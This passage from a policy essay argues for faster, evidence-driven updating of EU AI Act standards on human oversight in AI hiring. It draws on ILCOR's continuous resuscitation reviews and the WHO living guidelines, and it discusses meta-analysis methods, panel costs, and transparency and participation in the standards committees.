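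The AI Act already provides for the third document. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, taking account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and to update them when necessary. A guideline needs no enquiry and no vote by 34 national bodies, so it could mention a new trial within months. However, its legal effect is weak. An employer's lawyer may treat it as binding anyway, which would help safety, but officials would then be setting requirements without the checks that apply to a standard.

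Because each reference is to a dated version, a better version of the test method would have no effect until the committee amended the standard. The Commission could avoid this delay by citing the specification directly and updating the citation when a new version appears. It would still have to read each version, but a ten-page test method is quicker to read than a whole standard.

### Continuous review in resuscitation

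None of these arrangements gives a committee a way to learn when the research has changed. Medicine has more experience with that problem than any other field, and resuscitation is a good example because its guidelines were once updated on a fixed cycle, much as standards are. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which brings together the councils that teach people how to treat a cardiac arrest, used to review all the science every five years. The councils then published new guidelines, in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015.

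ILCOR changed to continuous review after the 2015 edition. Its task forces keep a list of questions and decide which need attention. For some, they commission a full systematic review, which searches for every relevant study and assesses the quality of each. For others, they only map the existing research or check whether enough has appeared to justify a full review. They post draft conclusions online for public comment, and ILCOR has published a summary of new conclusions every year since 2017.

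The TTM2 trial shows how much time this can save. In March 2021, European guidelines recommended keeping unconscious survivors of cardiac arrest at a constant temperature between 32 and 36 degrees. Three months later, TTM2 reported results from about 1,900 patients, who were either cooled to 33 degrees or treated only to prevent fever. After six months, 50% of the cooled patients had died, compared with 48% of the others, so cooling had no visible benefit. ILCOR's task force reviewed the evidence that summer, and in January 2022 the European societies published a separate guideline that focused on preventing fever. Under the old cycle, hospitals would have waited until the next full edition in October 2025.

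Under ILCOR's continuous review, the councils still published complete editions of their guidelines in 2020 or 2021 and again in 2025, partly because millions of people learn resuscitation from courses and manuals, and retraining them every few months would be expensive and confusing. Continuous review lets the councils act early on the few urgent findings.

ILCOR also separates two jobs that a standards committee combines. Its task forces assess the science and recommend treatments, and the regional councils turn those recommendations into instructions suited to their own hospitals and ambulance services. An evidence panel for AI oversight could likewise report what the studies show and leave the wording of clauses to the committee. Because the panel would not need the power to make rules, it should be easier to set up.

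### When a new study changes a recommendation

Living guidelines are clinical guidelines that are updated as evidence arrives, and the people who maintain them watch some questions more closely than others. A question deserves constant attention if it matters for decisions, new studies are likely soon and those studies could plausibly change the answer. In human oversight, two questions that would meet these criteria are how useful explanations are and whether it helps to have recruiters decide first. The finding that people monitor reliable machines badly would need less attention, because another study confirming it would not change the answer.

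For each living question, staff run the same search every month or so and pass relevant studies to a panel. The panel combines the new results with the old ones and asks whether this changes its recommendation or makes it noticeably more or less certain. Most studies do neither, and the panel just records them.

Here is how that could work for the psychologist's study. Earlier experiments suggest that deciding first helps recruiters catch 5 percentage points more of the bad rankings, with a standard error of 5, meaning that chance alone would typically shift the estimate by about that much. Her trial finds a benefit of 20 points with a standard error of 4. The simplest method weights each result by one divided by its squared standard error:

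combined benefit = (5/25 + 20/16) / (1/25 + 1/16) ≈ 14 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 20 points. If the panel had decided beforehand that anything above 5 points was worth having, it would now recommend the measure.

But this method assumes that the true benefit is the same in every workplace. The two results are 15 points apart, a gap that chance does not easily explain. A common alternative, which allows for real differences between workplaces, estimates the benefit at 13 points, with an interval from −2 to 27. With that estimate, the panel would wait for another trial. The panel therefore has to choose its method before it sees the result, or its members could choose the method that gives the answer they prefer.

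Testing the evidence more often also raises the risk of false positives. If there is no real effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding one. With five equally spaced tests as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. A living guideline therefore needs a stricter threshold than a single review, or it will change more often than the evidence justifies.

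The World Health Organization's living guideline on COVID-19 drugs shows that frequent updates can keep advice current but may also mean reversing it. In November 2020 the WHO advised against the antiviral remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after a new trial, it recommended the drug for patients with milder illness at high risk of getting worse. In September 2022 it advised against two antibody treatments it had previously recommended, because laboratory tests suggested that they no longer worked against the Omicron variant. The original trials had been right, but the virus had since changed, just as an AI model can change after a trial of the people overseeing it.

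### What a panel for AI oversight would need

Living guidelines mainly take people's time. ILCOR relies heavily on volunteer clinicians and researchers, and still leaves many questions waiting. A panel on AI oversight would have fewer questions, but the studies would be harder to compare because one measures accuracy on bird pictures and another measures overrides in a hospital.

Three full-time staff to search, analyse and coordinate might cost roughly €100,000 each per year. Paying twelve panel members €600 a day for 15 days would add €108,000. The yearly total of about €410,000 is less than a third of what the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC each year for its work on standards. The automated meta-analysis of human–AI teams suggests that software could reduce the searching, though people would still have to check whether it had read the studies correctly.

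Funding the panel may be easier than meeting its other needs. It would need to see the draft clauses to tell which findings mattered. It would also need a published list of questions and members with no product to sell. Most importantly, the committee would need a duty to respond to the panel's advice, for example by deciding within six months whether to amend the standard, wait or reject the advice, and giving reasons. The psychologists who worked on medical alarms could not rely on such a duty and spent years persuading people.

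A panel's findings would also have some legal effect, even without a presumption of conformity. If the panel announced that recruiters using a particular screen approve nearly every bad ranking, a company using that screen might have to correct it at once under the AI Act. Companies therefore have good reason to want such a panel to be careful, and some may prefer not to have one.

### Who takes part

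The faster the procedure, the more the result depends on who is already taking part. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose whom they represent, and release minutes and working documents.

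The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, her office announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent.

The Commission's reply to her shows that even it knows little about who writes the drafts. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under those rules,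 companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose their technical knowledge.

That is a fair objection to excluding companies, but a weak one to publishing experts' employers, because an expert can have an interest and declare it. The Commission also argues that disclosure might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. This argument applies more naturally to draft texts, which national bodies sell, than to a list of names.

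On dominance by industry, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an "independent" may be a consultant whose clients include AI companies, a tie the complainant wanted disclosed. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text or who can attend a five-day meeting.

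Trade unions and consumers have some influence. ETUC has led the committee's inclusiveness group since it began in January 2023, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. SBS leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard. However, EU funding is uneven. ANEC receives €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, but ETUC, the one that would speak for recruiters, receives €366,000.

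Rejected applicants have no seat of their own. Their closest representative is probably Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, which participates actively and whose members deal with discrimination. Nobody seems to have counted the human-factors researchers, and the questionnaire's category of academics doesn't show how many are psychologists.

The Commission's checklist for assessing standards would limit what even a psychologist on a standards committee could contribute. Under the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A clause on what the screen shows fits that rule, but one on how many applications a recruiter may handle in an hour, or how much training she needs, fits badly, although workload and expertise are among the better-supported influences on how people use AI advice.

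The proposed regulation would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society and academia. It would also make standards developed under EU law free to read, through dedicated repositories. Both changes would help the psychologist. But free access would reduce the standards bodies' sales, and the small-business groups fear that the lost income will be made up by cutting support for experts who attend meetings. The psychologist could then read the standards for free but be unable to afford travel to the committee meetings where they are revised.

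ANEC supports timely standards as long as speed does not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it also wants a permanent multidisciplinary team inside the Commission to assess standards, instead of the outside consultants used now. If that team included people who study human behaviour, it could also host the evidence panel.

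### How often a company should have to change its product

The formula for the age of the evidence gives a rough comparison of these remedies. D is again the time from the cutoff for new research until the standard takes legal effect, and R is the time between editions. The values for D and R are optimistic but possible assumptions.

| Remedy | D (years) | R (years) | Average age | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
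| Current slow cycle | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| First edition two years faster, revisions unchanged | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Drafting two years faster for revisions too | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Cited technical specification, new version every four years | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly guideline based on an evidence panel | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row looks best but has the least legal effect. For a guideline, D can only mean the time to publication. If a guideline had the force of a cited standard, the conditions for a lawful product could change every year, and each change costs money. Suppose the ranking company has 200 customers with ten recruiters each, and each recruiter needs an hour to learn a new screen. Each redesign would take 2,000 working hours, and eight yearly redesigns would take 16,000, not counting the engineers' work or repeats of the test with planted errors.

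Frequent change is worthwhile only if the changes are right. A rule that followed each synthesis of research on explanations would have changed direction twice in five years, and recruiters who had adapted to both changes might reasonably ignore the next improvement. Small providers would suffer most, because a redesign costs them nearly as much as it costs a competitor with fifty times as many customers.

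Reaching consensus slows updates to standards, but some of the delay is useful. It gives other researchers time to repeat a study and lets the people who will use a screen explain why it won't work when they are busy. Eight years is longer than necessary, though, since a large trial of recruiters could be repeated in two or three.

The case for speed is also stronger for removing a requirement than for adding one. If good studies show that a prescribed screen fails, the Commission can restrict the citation of that clause without knowing what should replace it, and companies can look for something better. Requiring every company to adopt one particular new screen is riskier, because a mistake would spread to all of them. It therefore makes sense to demand less evidence for removing a clause than for adding one. The current rules are close to the opposite. Removing a clause takes a formal objection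 with no deadline, while a new measure can enter the next edition on whatever evidence the committee finds persuasive.
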